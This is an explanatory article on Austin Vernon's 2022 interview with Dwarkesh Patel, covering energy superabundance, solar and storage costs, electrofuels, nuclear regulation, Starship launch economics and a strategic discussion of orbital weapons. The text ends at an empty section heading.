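# Austin Vernon's 2022 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on energy superabundance

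## What was the interview, and how was it received?

On 8 September 2022, Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Austin Vernon, a chemical engineer, on his podcast, then called The Lunar Society and now the Dwarkesh Podcast. They discussed many topics, including *Energy Superabundance*, a paper Vernon wrote with the economist Eli Dourado. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a nonprofit at Utah State University, published the paper in June 2022. *Energy Superabundance* makes the case for energy so cheap and plentiful that people could consume far more of it than they do now.

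Patel's episode *Austin Vernon* (2022) lasts two hours and 23 minutes. It ranges from orbital weapons to car factories, nuclear regulation and picking stocks, but much of it concerns how much richer people would get if energy or transport became several times cheaper, and what would hold them back instead.

### Vernon and Patel

Patel opened by asking for an "identity reveal", since readers knew little about Vernon beyond one small image that came with the paper. Vernon said he had a degree in chemical engineering, had worked at a large processing plant and had taught himself to program. The plant ran 99.7% of the time and the staff earned their bonuses by keeping it running, so any proposed change frightened them. Vernon had left about five years before the interview and had written software since, including a data service for the oil and gas industry that still had paying customers.

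By September 2022 Vernon had spent almost a year, mostly alone and in his garage, working on turning carbon dioxide into fuels and chemicals. His device was an electrolyzer, which uses electricity to drive a chemical reaction. It has two flat electrodes, pressed close together to cut electrical resistance. At one, carbon dioxide becomes a more complex molecule such as ethylene, ethanol or methane, and at the other, water splits and gives off oxygen. Fuels made this way from electricity, water and carbon dioxide are called electrofuels. The flat shape made it plausible to work in a garage, because output grows with the area of the plate and an engineer can learn a good deal about a larger plate by testing one of 100 square centimeters. Conventional chemical engineering, by contrast, strongly favors enormous plants. Vernon acknowledged that the technology had far to go, guessing that all the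 carbon dioxide electrolyzers in the world made kilograms a day of products that industry makes by the millions of tons. He also had a stake in the argument for abundant energy, since he estimated that such fuels would become profitable only when the price of electricity fell well below what solar power cost at the time.

Patel lived in Texas and had a background in software. He had interned at Protocol Labs, the company that built IPFS, the file-sharing network where Vernon first hosted his blog. He told listeners that he could not have prepared for such a technical guest without Sonya Gupta's help, and at one point he admitted that much of the chemistry had gone over his head. His better challenges were about economics, such as when he asked why the economy had kept growing after the 1970s if energy use per person had not.

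Vernon has since moved from making fuel to storing heat. His post *Building Ultra Cheap Energy Storage for Solar PV* (18 August 2025) describes Standard Thermal, a company he had led for about two years. Solar panels next to a factory or power station feed electric heaters buried in a large mound of dirt, which reaches 600 °C or more. Fluid in pipes carries the heat out when the customer needs it, months later if necessary. A ton of dirt holds about 20 kilowatt-hours of heat for every 100 degrees of warming, so a swing of 400 degrees stores 80 kilowatt-hours. At a dollar a ton to pile up, the dirt costs little more than a cent per kilowatt-hour of capacity. The heaters and pipes cost far more, and Vernon's target for the whole store was under ten cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly a thousandth of the cost of batteries. Only 40 to 45% of the energy is recovered if the customer wants electricity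 instead of heat.

In August 2025 the company had three permanent employees and a 100-kilowatt test site in Oklahoma. Ten months of destructive testing had left large piles of failed heaters. Vernon planned to raise money early in 2026 and build the first systems for customers that year. A Hacker News thread on the announcement received 99 points. A poster on the forum Tildes reported seeing no news coverage of the company yet.

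He presented the company as one part of making the 2022 paper come true, but it also marked a change in emphasis. He had told Patel that he did not see storage as a limit, because energy-intensive work such as making methane could run whenever the sun shone. Three years later he summarized the new post by saying that solar "still needs storage cheap enough to move energy between seasons". The two views are compatible, since a town needs heating in January even if a chemical plant can perhaps wait for a sunny day. Vernon's list of posts has sixteen for 2023 and five for 2024, and he explained that he was studying at night instead of writing. The blog was still active in July 2026.

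### What he claimed, and where he had written it

Vernon had already written down most of what he told Patel. The claim that solar power could bring energy superabundance comes from his paper with Dourado. The claim that Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket, could become a cheap carrier of weapons comes from his post *SpaceX's Starship* (2022), published on 6 April, which starts from SpaceX's goal of a marginal launch cost as low as $10 per kilogram. He had argued in *Why Doesn't Software Show Up in Productivity?* (2021), published on 10 August, that software is less like electricity or steel than like a management technique, which spreads slowly as the best firms outgrow the rest. His advice on alpha, meaning investment returns above what the risk would normally earn, follows *What it Takes to Beat the Market* (2021), published on 14 September, which attributes such returns to work and to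 knowledge that other investors lack.

The written versions are the better guide to the numbers. Patel's chapter marks give nuclear power almost 25 minutes, software 22 and solar two, and the solar chapter turns out to be largely about subsidies and fusion. Vernon's reasons for expecting solar power at $10 a megawatt-hour take up a few sentences in the middle of the nuclear discussion. (His remarks on nuclear power, for their part, run close to a post he had published the day before the episode.)

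The transcript also contains errors. It has "JDM" for JDAM, a kit that turns an old bomb into a guided one, and "Dimming" for W. Edwards Deming, the American quality-control theorist whose ideas Toyota adopted. Where Vernon compares Starship with the B-52 bomber, the transcript has "more emissions per day", but he must have meant "missions". One electricity price is given in dollars "a megawatt", which is a unit of power, when it should be per megawatt-hour.

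### The units

A watt measures how fast something uses energy, much as miles per hour measure how fast a car goes. In his response to the paper, *Energy Superabundance is Within Our Reach* (2023), the blogger Tom Evslin writes that he gets the same light from a 6.5-watt LED bulb that he used to get from a 100-watt incandescent one. Ten of the old bulbs draw one kilowatt, so in an hour they use one kilowatt-hour, enough to run one of the LEDs for more than six days.

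A convenient measure of a country's energy use is kilowatts per person. One kilowatt per person is equivalent to ten 100-watt bulbs burning day and night for each resident. The figure includes each person's share of the energy that factories, farms, trucks and aircraft use, so much of a rich country's total never passes through household meters. Vernon told Patel that he and Dourado had in mind a doubling of energy use in rich countries and something closer to a tenfold rise in Africa.

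Primary energy is energy in its raw form, such as coal, oil or sunlight, before people convert it into something they can use. A power station that turns 40% of the heat from its coal into electricity has to burn coal at a rate of 250 watts to light a 100-watt bulb, and statisticians count the full 250 watts as primary energy. Gasoline cars also waste most of their fuel as heat. These losses make primary energy use difficult to compare over time. If a country replaces coal plants with solar panels and gasoline cars with electric ones, its primary energy use may well fall, depending on how its statisticians count sunlight, even though its people have just as much light and drive just as far.

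Wholesale electricity trades by the megawatt-hour, which is a thousand kilowatt-hours. A price of $25 per megawatt-hour is therefore 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, running the old 100-watt bulb for ten hours costs 2.5 cents, and using one kilowatt continuously for a year costs $219. Household bills are higher because customers also pay for wires, maintenance and billing. In the interview, Vernon put solar power at about $25 per megawatt-hour, perhaps a little more after recent price rises, and hoped for $10. He put the newest approved type of reactor at $40 to $50 at best, and more likely as much as $80.

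A thousand cubic feet of natural gas holds about 0.29 megawatt-hours of heat, so the $3 to $4 that Vernon gave as the American trading price for 2025 equals roughly $10 to $14 per megawatt-hour. Even at $10 per megawatt-hour, solar electricity only roughly matches the price of American gas as a source of heat, and turning that electricity into methane loses some of the energy. Solar compares much better in countries that import their gas.

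### Reception of the interview

There is little to report about how people reacted to the interview itself. *Austin Vernon* (2022), a page on the YouTube-summary site Glasp, gives an undated count of about 1,500 views, and the episode's own page shows no comments. The count excludes people who listened on Apple Podcasts, Spotify or other audio services.

Glasp's summary represents the episode poorly. It mentions energy only in the title and otherwise covers software, Toyota and Tesla. It also presents "metal manufacturing" as the name of Tesla's production method, although Vernon told Patel that he made up the phrase because it sounded funny, and that a reader later wrote to him asking to learn more about it.

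### Reception of the blog

In February 2021, about three months before the first page of Vernon's own blog went up, the economist Tyler Cowen published an email from him on Marginal Revolution under the title *The energy optimism of Austin Vernon*. In it Vernon predicted that carbon emissions would plunge in most developed countries within a decade. One of his reasons was that solar panels had become so cheap that developers could connect 300 megawatts of them to equipment that could send only 100 megawatts to the grid, and so supply the full 100 megawatts even under cloud. He added that part of him believed carbon dioxide in the air would be back to pre-industrial levels between 2070 and 2100, and that industry would then run short of carbon.

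When Patel asked about that last forecast in the interview, Vernon softened it. He still thought a shortage was extremely likely eventually. But he had calculated that even if the world made ten times as much plastic as now, buried all of it and emitted no other carbon, the drawdown would take a little over a hundred years, so a shortage by 2100 would require a lot of growth.

The software post drew the widest response of the four texts at the time. Cowen linked to it in Marginal Revolution's *Why software hasn’t done more to improve productivity* (2021) and called it "quite interesting", and a column on the New Zealand news site Scoop recommended it. Readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News argued with it. One commenter, in the thread of the same title (2021), objected that mechanization drove farming productivity for decades, that computerized planning and precision planting drive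 it now, and that steady growth may hide one technology taking over from another. The objection is serious because productivity statistics alone cannot distinguish software that adds little from software that replaces a fading source of growth.

Vernon's near-anonymity was part of how people saw him. When Patel asked on Twitter for questions to put to him, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, suggested "Why so shady?" Vernon laughed and recalled an earlier tweet, which he thought was also Berger's, saying roughly that the writer didn't know who Vernon was or whether he was credible, but found his work interesting. Vernon said he was happy for his ideas to be well known but was less interested in being famous himself. In his *FAQ* (2021), which he updates from time to time, he describes a readership that "isn't massive" but leans heavily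 toward technical people. That audience may have suited his purposes. He told Patel that the electrolysis project grew out of a blog post and the conversation it led to with Brian Heligman, and that he would have written far less if one of his early posts had not found readers on Hacker News.

### Reception of the paper

The paper circulated more widely than the interview, mostly among people who already wanted fewer obstacles to building. Evslin called it fascinating and highlighted its examples of what cheap energy would allow: desalinated water, homes in places now too dry or too hot, indoor farms, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. He did not test its figures. He quoted at length a passage about permits, including the complaint that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had never, since it began in 1975, taken a reactor license from first application to operation. On Patel's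 podcast, however, Vernon had said that people oversold regulation as the explanation for nuclear power's troubles, and that critics would count the commission as a success if they were consistent.

Dourado also made the argument on other podcasts. The paper was central to his conversation with Juliette Sellgren on The Great Antidote, and AdamSmithWorks' *Extra* (2023), which accompanied the episode, raised two awkward questions about the paper. If American rules are what holds energy back, why don't countries with lighter rules already have the innovations? And would reforming environmental review be transformative, or only a marginal improvement? The first question is harder for the paper, because if its diagnosis is correct, there should be evidence of those innovations somewhere.

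By 2026 politicians were using the phrase. Fisher and Simon (2026), in *The Doomslayers Are Shaping America’s Energy Policy*, reported that governors from the American West had just finished a series of workshops titled "energy superabundance", and wrote that the phrase would have been politically toxic a few years earlier. They do not connect the workshops to Vernon and Dourado. They credit the late economist Julian Simon with the thinking behind the new mood, and their main example of abundance is shale oil and gas, whereas Vernon's was solar panels.

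## Can energy become cheap enough for people to use several times more?

### How much energy, and at what price

In 2019, people around the world used primary energy at an average rate of 2.4 kilowatts each, and Americans used 9.2. In *Energy Superabundance*, Vernon and Dourado (2022) call a society's energy superabundant when it uses 40 kilowatts per person, though they admit that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. That is about twice what Iceland uses per person, and Iceland has so much hydroelectric power that companies build aluminum plants there. To reach 40 kilowatts, Americans would have to use more than four times as much energy as they did in 2019. Their use per person had gone down slightly over the previous four decades, from 10.8 kilowatts in 1979.

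In the interview, Vernon described a smaller increase for rich countries, a doubling that would take Americans to about 18 kilowatts per person, still less than Iceland uses. He applied the tenfold rise to African countries that have no coal, little gas, and roads too poor to bring fuel in.

How far prices would have to fall depends on how strongly buyers respond to them. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. Vernon and Dourado take a long-run figure of −0.572 for energy from a survey of earlier studies, so a 1% price cut leads people to use about 0.57% more. If that relation holds at every price, price is proportional to quantity raised to the power of −1/0.572, or about −1.75. Doubling the quantity then multiplies the price by 0.3, which is the 70% fall in their paper. Going from 9.2 to 40 kilowatts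 per person multiplies the quantity by 4.35 and the price by 0.077, a fall of about 92%. Americans would then spend about a third as much on energy as they do now.

A fall of 92% from the $25 per megawatt-hour that Vernon quoted for solar power would leave a price of about $2, less than half the lowest price he has since suggested solar might reach. (The comparison is rough, because the elasticity covers all forms of energy at the prices users pay.)

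The calculation also holds incomes fixed. Richer people heat bigger houses and travel more, so they buy more energy at any given price, and the price would not have to fall as far. If American incomes doubled and energy demand rose in proportion, the price would have to fall 74% for use to reach 40 kilowatts. If doubling incomes raised demand by only about 40%, the price would have to fall 86%. The second assumption seems safer, because Americans have grown richer since 1979 without using more energy per person. Vernon and Dourado cite British evidence that demand for lighting, heating and travel responded much more strongly to income in the 1800s than it does today.

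Their better argument is that the elasticity comes from things people already do with energy, and that new uses become worthwhile at particular prices. They estimate that at around $30 per megawatt-hour, limestone made from seawater could compete with mined limestone, even though making it takes 2.5 megawatt-hours of electricity per ton and mining takes about 0.01. Desert sand is too fine and smooth for concrete, but builders could heat it until the grains clump together, using roughly a megawatt-hour per ton. Supplying the whole world this way would take about a third of all the energy people use now. If enough such demand exists at $20 or $30, energy use could multiply well before the price reached $2. But nobody has observed this demand yet, and cheap energy would change little in some industries, such as steel, where coal is only about a sixth of the cost.

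### Solar power at $10 per megawatt-hour

Vernon thought solar power could reach $10 without a scientific breakthrough. He told Patel that builders could lay panels on the ground instead of mounting them on racks, replace glass that lasts for decades with plastic, and add another layer to each panel to produce more electricity. He had already pointed out in *Simple Solutions Power Solar's Advance* (2022) that panels made up a shrinking share of a solar farm's cost. He expected power at $10 to attract factories with no connection to the grid.

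His starting figure was a little low. Analysts compare power sources by levelized cost, the average cost of each megawatt-hour over a plant's life, including construction and finance. The investment bank Lazard estimated this cost at $28 to $41 per megawatt-hour for new American solar farms without subsidies, according to pv magazine's *Utility scale solar reaches LCOE of $0.028-$0.041/kWh in the US, Lazard finds* (2021).

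The American cost has risen since then. Utility Dive reported that Lazard's range for 2026 is $40 to $98. General inflation accounts for part of the rise, and pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, Lazard says* (2026) attributes the latest increase to capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and supply chains. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, found a worldwide average of $44 in 2025, the same as in 2024. The average was $35 in India, $36 in China and $62 in the United States.

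Yet solar panels and batteries have become cheaper faster than Vernon and Dourado expected. They wrote that panels at $200 per kilowatt and battery packs at $50 to $75 per kilowatt-hour would not be surprising by 2030. By August 2025, Vernon put the world market price of panels at $80 per kilowatt. Dardour and colleagues found that complete four-hour battery installations in China, which include much more than the packs, cost less than $70 per kilowatt-hour that year.

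Cheap panels have not made electricity cheap because panels are now a small part of the cost of a solar farm. Vernon cites Lazard's 2025 figures, which put the cost of an American solar farm at about $1,150 per kilowatt. The panels account for only $200 to $250 of that, even at American prices, so the farm would still cost over $900 per kilowatt if the panels were free. Equipment for preparing the electricity and sending it to the grid costs more than $300 per kilowatt. Financing also affects the price of electricity. Dardour and colleagues found that the cost of installing solar fell by about 6% in 2025, but a higher cost of capital canceled the saving.

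Vernon would make energy cheaper by generating solar power off the grid. He would mount the panels nearly flat on light racks next to the customer, without motors to turn them toward the sun or equipment to prepare power for export to the grid. Each panel would produce less, but two to three times as many would fit on the same land. He estimates that an American array built this way costs $300 to $350 per kilowatt and produces electricity for as little as $16 per megawatt-hour. With panels at world prices, his figures imply roughly $10 per megawatt-hour.

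So the 2022 target may be within reach, but only for direct current used in daylight by a customer beside the panels. These estimates also come from someone whose company depends on them being right, and its test array is only 100 kilowatts. In *Expanding the Universal Marginal Energy Source* (2025), Vernon goes further, estimating close to $5 under his most optimistic assumptions, with the whole array costing $100 per kilowatt.

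Ordinary solar farms are still far from $10. Dardour and colleagues project that installation costs will fall about 40% by 2035. Even if the cost of the electricity fell just as fast, the world average would still be about $26.

High financing costs are a further problem for African countries, where Vernon hoped for the largest gains. Solar panels suit places with bad roads because one modern panel produces as much electricity over 30 years as ten tons of coal. But buyers pay for panels up front, so financing costs affect the price of the electricity. Dardour and colleagues' model attributes 56% of the variation in these costs to national conditions such as interest rates, inflation and the risk of government default. The same solar farm can therefore produce much more expensive electricity in a poor country than in a rich one.

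### Storage

Vernon dismissed the idea that storage would limit energy use. He said people will pay a lot to keep an air conditioner running, so batteries can serve demand that cannot wait. Other uses, such as making chemicals or rocket fuel, can wait until power is available. Anyone who worked out how to use solar power at $10 whenever it was available would beat a competitor paying $40.

This leaves out the cost of idle machinery. The average new solar farm in 2025 produced 16% of what it would at full power around the clock. A chemical plant powered only by such a farm, and large enough to use all its output at noon, would make about a sixth of what it could make running continuously. Each ton of product would have to cover about six times as much of the plant's construction cost. Cheap electricity makes up for that only if the machinery is also cheap and can withstand stopping and starting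 every day.

Vernon wrote in August 2025 that solar still needed seasonal storage. The main change since 2022 was the customer he had in mind. In 2022 he was thinking of new industries whose operations could be planned around sunlight, while in 2025 he wanted to replace the fuel in existing factories and power stations. Industrial heat makes up more than 10% of the world's energy use, and almost all the factories that use it run continuously or on fixed daily cycles. Panel prices had also fallen enough that the timing of solar power was a bigger obstacle than its cost. He had been moving in this direction since at least 2023, when he argued for storing heat in bricks.

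Vernon puts the typical American requirement at 1,500 megawatt-hours of storage for each megawatt of steady output, or about two months' supply. That much battery storage would cost $210 million per megawatt at the 2025 world average of $140 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. His heated mounds of dirt would cost $150,000 per megawatt at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the ceiling he set for them.

Batteries do much better at covering nights. Dardour and colleagues estimate that solar power with enough batteries to meet demand 95% of the time costs just under $85 per megawatt-hour at good sites, down from more than $100 in 2020. They project a further fall of about 40% by 2035, which would bring it to roughly $50. Many households and offices would accept that price, but it is far too high for an industry that needs $10.

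In *The Solarmaxxing of Abundance and Its Critics*, Seaver Wang warns against relying mainly on solar power, even for the ordinary grid. Solar farms in a region all produce most at midday, so each new one adds to the midday surplus and earns less. The grid still needs other plants for mornings, nights and cloudy weeks. Distant solar farms also need more power lines, which already account for a growing share of household bills. Wang wants more solar power, but alongside nuclear, geothermal and long-duration storage.

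Official projections support the point about the glut. The US Energy Information Administration's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates nearly equal costs for solar and onshore wind plants opening in 2031, at $58 and $57 per megawatt-hour. But it projects that companies will build almost no new solar that year and considerably more wind, because wind power is worth more to the grid in some regions. Vernon would agree with much of this. He wrote in 2022 that solar would not supply all of our electricity. His off-grid designs don't need the grid's wires, but they also don't give households cheaper power in January.

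### Electrofuels and the carbon shortage

Fuel made from electricity can be stored for months and moved by pipe or tanker, so it would help with both seasonal changes in power supply and the limits of power lines. Vernon told Patel that it would also cap the price of oil, because no one would pay more for oil than it cost to make a substitute from air and water.

Vernon admired the approach of Terraform Industries, which makes methane, the main ingredient of natural gas. The company uses electricity to split hydrogen from water, captures carbon dioxide, and combines the two in a reaction that fertilizer plants have used for decades. Vernon said Terraform was aiming for electricity at $10 per megawatt-hour. Products that sell for more per ton, such as ethylene and ethanol, could break even at electricity prices between $10 and $20.

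The break-even for methane depends on how much electricity it takes to make. If half of the electricity's energy ends up in the gas, making a million BTU (about a thousand cubic feet, or 0.293 megawatt-hours of heat) takes 0.586 megawatt-hours of electricity.

| Electricity, per megawatt-hour | Where the price comes from | Cost of power in a million BTU of gas |
|---|---|---|
| $44 | World average for new solar farms, 2025 | $25.80 |
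| $25 | Vernon's figure for solar in 2022 | $14.70 |
| $16 | Vernon's 2025 estimate for an off-grid American array | $9.40 |
| $10 | Terraform's target, according to Vernon | $5.90 |
| $5 | Vernon's most optimistic case | $2.90 |

These figures leave out the cost of equipment. Even at $10 per megawatt-hour, the electricity alone costs more than American gas at its 2025 trading price of $3 to $4. Most American customers pay 1.5 to 3 times that price once pipelines and storage are included, which leaves some room to charge more. Terraform's founder, Casey Handmer, told Patrick McKenzie in *Energy economics and rocket science with Casey Handmer* that the company could make money at current solar prices. By the arithmetic above, it would need very cheap machinery or customers who pay well over the American trading price.

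Electrofuels also show a weakness in the 40-kilowatt definition of superabundance. A country that replaced all its natural gas with synthetic gas made at 50% efficiency would move closer to that threshold because it would use twice as much energy to keep the same houses just as warm.

The carbon shortage that Vernon predicted would result from the same technology. Each ton of polyethylene, the most common plastic, contains the carbon from more than three tons of carbon dioxide. If manufacturers took that carbon from the air, governments might one day have to tax its removal. Vernon and Dourado wrote that a shortage could be 75 or 750 years away, a vaguer estimate than the one in Vernon's email to Cowen. All of this depends on electricity regularly costing less than $20 per megawatt-hour.

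### Nuclear power

Vernon thought large nuclear reactors were a poor bet, mostly for economic reasons, even though they avoid the storage problem by running through the night and the winter. They take thousands of workers years to build, and customers can easily get electricity from other sources. He told Patel that the steam turbine and condenser alone make a plant uncompetitive in most open power markets. For the same reason, he was skeptical of fusion designs that boil water. Coolants other than water have their own problems: sodium catches fire in air, helium leaks and molten salt corrodes metal.

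In *A Nuclear Fission Regulatory Blank Slate* (2025), Vernon attributes much of nuclear plants' complexity to physics. After operators stop the chain reaction, the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat, so the plant must be able to cool its fuel through any disaster. Neutrons can also make ordinary materials dangerous. For example, specks of a cobalt alloy used in valves can rub off, pass through the reactor and become cobalt-60, a strong source of gamma rays. A nuclear plant employs 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size, and Vernon does not attribute the whole difference to regulators.

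Recent cost estimates are higher than the $40 to $80 Vernon gave Patel. Lazard's 2026 range is $175 to $255. The EIA's average for advanced reactors opening in 2031 is $88, but that is after tax credits.

Vernon defends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by pointing to its use of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the chance of each failure and combine them into the chance of an accident. After the commission adopted this approach, operators could repair a leaking pump while the reactor ran on its backups, instead of hoping the pump would last. American plants ran about 60% of the time around 1980 and now run more than 90%, so the same reactors produce about 50% more electricity. Deregulation was making coal and gas cheaper over the same period. In Vernon's account, utilities stopped ordering reactors largely because they no longer needed them.

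He also argued that the safety standard is looser than critics suppose. He said it allows damage to a reactor once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large release of radiation once in 100,000. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) With ten times as many reactors, he said, a release like Fukushima's would almost certainly happen within a lifetime. That overstates the risk under the standard. The United States had 93 reactors, so ten times as many would accumulate 74,400 reactor-years in 80 years. The expected number of large releases is 0.744, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.744), or about 52%. Reactor damage, the lesser kind of accident, would be nearly certain, since the standard would allow about seven cases in that time. Vernon added that new designs, which cool themselves without pumps, can be orders of magnitude safer than the standard. If they were ten times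 safer, the chance of a large release would fall to about 7%.

Vernon was excited about very small reactors. NASA and the national laboratories built a prototype called KRUSTY in a few years for less than $20 million. It produced one kilowatt, and its only moving part was the engine on top. Because so little could go wrong, its builders had far less to prove. Small reactors could also do jobs that nothing else does, such as powering a remote base or, eventually, a phone that never needs charging, so customers would pay a premium for them. But selling reactors at a premium does not make energy cheap, and he noted in 2025 that small reactors typically need more fuel because more neutrons escape without hitting anything useful.

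The strongest reply on large reactors is that they used to be built quickly and cheaply. Abundance Institute's *The New Atomic Age* (2025) gives the example of Connecticut Yankee, which took about five years and $1 billion in today's money to build. The institute blames the change since then on regulation, especially the assumption that any dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size, and the rule that plants must keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Works in Progress' *Taming the stars* (2023) also argues that nuclear power can be cheap and safe but that most Western countries all but prohibit it. A reader's comment under Wang's essay, which links to reactor entrepreneur Jack Devanney's newsletter, puts nuclear electricity in the late 1960s at three cents per kilowatt-hour in today's money. That is $30 per megawatt-hour, less than the average new solar farm achieves now,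 and it would be available at night.

Vernon calls Devanney's critique one of the few coherent ones and describes its proposals at length. They include buffer zones around plants, private insurance and a radiation model that assumes less harm from low doses, though Vernon does not claim the expertise to endorse that model. Nuclear power's early record was less reassuring on safety than on cost. Vernon counts at least three damaging accidents at American reactors within a few years in the 1970s. Even at $30, nuclear electricity would cost too much to make competitive methane.

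President Trump's Executive Order 14300 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review all its regulations, and more than 25 rulemakings are under way, according to Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). A new licensing rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, as *The Specification* notes. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing accident risk explicitly against other costs and benefits, which is close to what Vernon wanted, a debate about actual numbers. Hanson (2025), in *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation*, objects that the administration is also trying to avoid the commission's public licensing process, and may do more harm than good. Reactors built under the new rules should be much cheaper if regulation is the main reason they cost so much, but most of the cost will remain if Vernon is right that it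 isn't.

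## What could cheap rocket launches change in transport and war?

Vernon expected the cost of reaching orbit to fall further than the cost of energy. He told Patel that Starship would make launches about 100 times cheaper for cargo and 1,000 times cheaper for people. He thought people paid little attention to plans for the Moon and Mars and had trouble imagining rocket travel between cities, so he wrote about Starship as a weapon partly to get their attention.

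The price implied by "100 times cheaper" depends on the starting point. Patel said that putting a kilogram into space cost around $20,000 in the 1990s and $2,000 more recently, and asked what would become possible at $200. That is a hundredfold fall from the 1990s price, but the same fall from the recent price would give $20. The $10 target in Vernon's 2022 post on Starship covers only SpaceX's cost for one more flight, excluding the design, factories and launch pads, so customers would pay more.

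### Starship in late 2026

In his post, Vernon gave Starship a "decent probability" of reaching orbit in 2022. It reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The ship released 26 satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, but SpaceX cut the flight short because an engine had shut down early during the ascent.

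The next flight, which began on 13 November, went better. *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (Boyle, 2026) describes how the ship circled the Earth 14 times, released another 26 satellites and returned after 22.5 hours to its launch tower in Texas, where two mechanical arms caught it. The arms had caught the booster, the rocket's lower stage, on three earlier flights. This time a fuel-system alarm sent the booster into the sea, so SpaceX had still not recovered both stages from the same flight.

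Full reuse determines the cost of a launch. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* reports cost figures from the prospectus for SpaceX's 2026 public share sale. The historical average was $18,500 per kilogram, and SpaceX's current main rocket, Falcon 9, brought it down to $2,700. SpaceX expects Starship to cut the historical average by as much as 99%, which works out at $185 per kilogram. That is close to Patel's $200 and more than 18 times Vernon's $10.

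Tim Farrar, a satellite market analyst, was less hopeful in May 2026. *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes his estimate that a launch could cost as much as $100 million if SpaceX cannot reuse the whole rocket. With a full load of 100 metric tons, that would be $1,000 per kilogram, perhaps not much less than SpaceX spends per kilogram to fly Falcon 9. The November catch makes this outcome less likely, but SpaceX still has to show that it can refly recovered ships cheaply.

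| Cost per kilogram | Where the figure comes from | Cost of launching 100 tons |
|---|---|---|
| $18,500 | Historical average | $1.85 billion |
| $2,700 | Falcon 9 | $270 million |
| $1,000 | Farrar's upper estimate for Starship without full reuse | $100 million |
| $185 | SpaceX's aim for Starship | $18.5 million |
| $10 | Target in Vernon's post | $1 million |

The 100-ton payload is a goal. The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* (2026) reports that the current version of Starship should carry up to 100 tons, or 60 of the new Starlink satellites. The first two loads to reach orbit had 26 satellites each.

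Launch prices also have to cover development costs. SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship by spring 2026, compared with roughly $400 million to develop Falcon 9, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*, a Reuters report. Recovering $15 billion over 1,000 full flights would add $150 per kilogram to the price.

A thousand flights is a long way off. Vernon's post describes a plan for each booster to fly every few hours, which would spread the fixed costs over many flights. SpaceX flew Starship four times between January and mid-November 2026. It wants thousands of launches a year, but the Reuters report lists some of the obstacles. One launch takes the equivalent of 244 tanker trucks of natural gas, and about a million gallons of water to dampen the vibration from the engines. Chris Quilty, president of a space research firm, said the water system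 could not support launches on that scale. He also asked whether SpaceX could repeat its successes. A gas pipeline, which Vernon had assumed, would replace the trucks, but SpaceX would still need enough water and a heat shield that can survive repeated re-entries.

Finding enough cargo may be just as hard. *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an unofficial collection of quotations and figures from SpaceX's American share filing, gives the company's total for 2025 as 2,213 tons in 170 launches. Twenty-three full Starships could carry all of that. Thousands of flights a year would need customers who do not exist yet, many of whom will appear only after launches become cheap. SpaceX hopes to supply much of the demand itself, with satellites that run AI. The first risk listed in its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) is failure or delay in making Starship reusable and flying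 it often.

### Overwhelming expensive defenses

Vernon argued that Starship could deliver so many cheap weapons that defenders would run out of interceptors or money first. In his example, the defender spends $10 million to stop a $100,000 weapon. China has already bought enough missiles to threaten American ships and bases anywhere near its coast, a strategy analysts call anti-access/area denial. But those missiles cost millions of dollars each, or tens of millions for the longest ranges, and he expected ships to shoot down the vast majority.

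He thought this would let the United States say credibly that no Chinese invasion fleet could cross the Taiwan Strait. He doubted that one could cross even in 2022. He said that few landings from the sea had ever succeeded and that Taiwan had been buying many anti-ship missiles, so area denial worked against China too. But he believed that uncertainty about the outcome made war more likely, and that Starship would remove that uncertainty. He added that he was not a full-time military analyst.

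The cost comparison with bombers depends heavily on SpaceX reaching its most ambitious target. Vernon puts the marginal cost of using a B-52 to fly bombs from Louisiana to East Asia at $50 per kilogram. Starship would cost a fifth as much at $10 per kilogram, but four times as much at Patel's figure of $200 and 20 times as much at Farrar's $1,000. An air force might pay extra for delivery in under half an hour, or to avoid risking a crew. But Starship would not be the cheaper "bomb truck" Vernon described at any price SpaceX has given investors reason to expect soon.

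The comparison with missiles is more convincing. At $185 per kilogram, launching a full load would cost $18.5 million, roughly the price of a single long-range missile. If each of Vernon's $100,000 weapons weighed a ton, launch would raise its cost to $285,000, and a defender firing a $10 million interceptor at it would spend 35 times as much. Even at $1,000 per kilogram, the defender would spend nine times as much. These ratios overstate the attacker's advantage, though, because defenders can ignore weapons that are going to miss. Vernon admitted that moving ships would be hard to hit.

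People often imagine that an object dropped from orbit would strike like a nuclear bomb. Vernon told Patel that they hadn't done the math. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the velocity (his post leaves out the half). Take the best-known proposal, a ten-ton metal rod, arriving at ten times the speed of sound, or about 3.4 kilometers per second:

½ × 10,000 kg × (3,400 m/s)² ≈ 58 billion joules

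A ton of TNT releases about 4.2 billion joules, so the rod carries the energy of roughly 14 tons. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons. Vernon estimated about ten tons for the rod and called it "a big bomb, but it's not a super weapon".

Patel pointed out that a limit on an object's speed also limits its energy. An object moving at low-orbit speed, about 7.8 kilometers per second, has about seven times the energy of its weight in TNT, and the atmosphere removes much of that on the way down. A full Starship load could therefore do great damage to a fleet or an air base, but far less than one nuclear missile can do to a city.

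Vernon said these weapons could not take ground, search a freighter or police a sea lane, so the United States would still need ordinary ships. China's short-range missiles would still keep those ships away from its coast. Submarines, small drones and hidden troops would be less vulnerable to such weapons than surface fleets.

### The arms race

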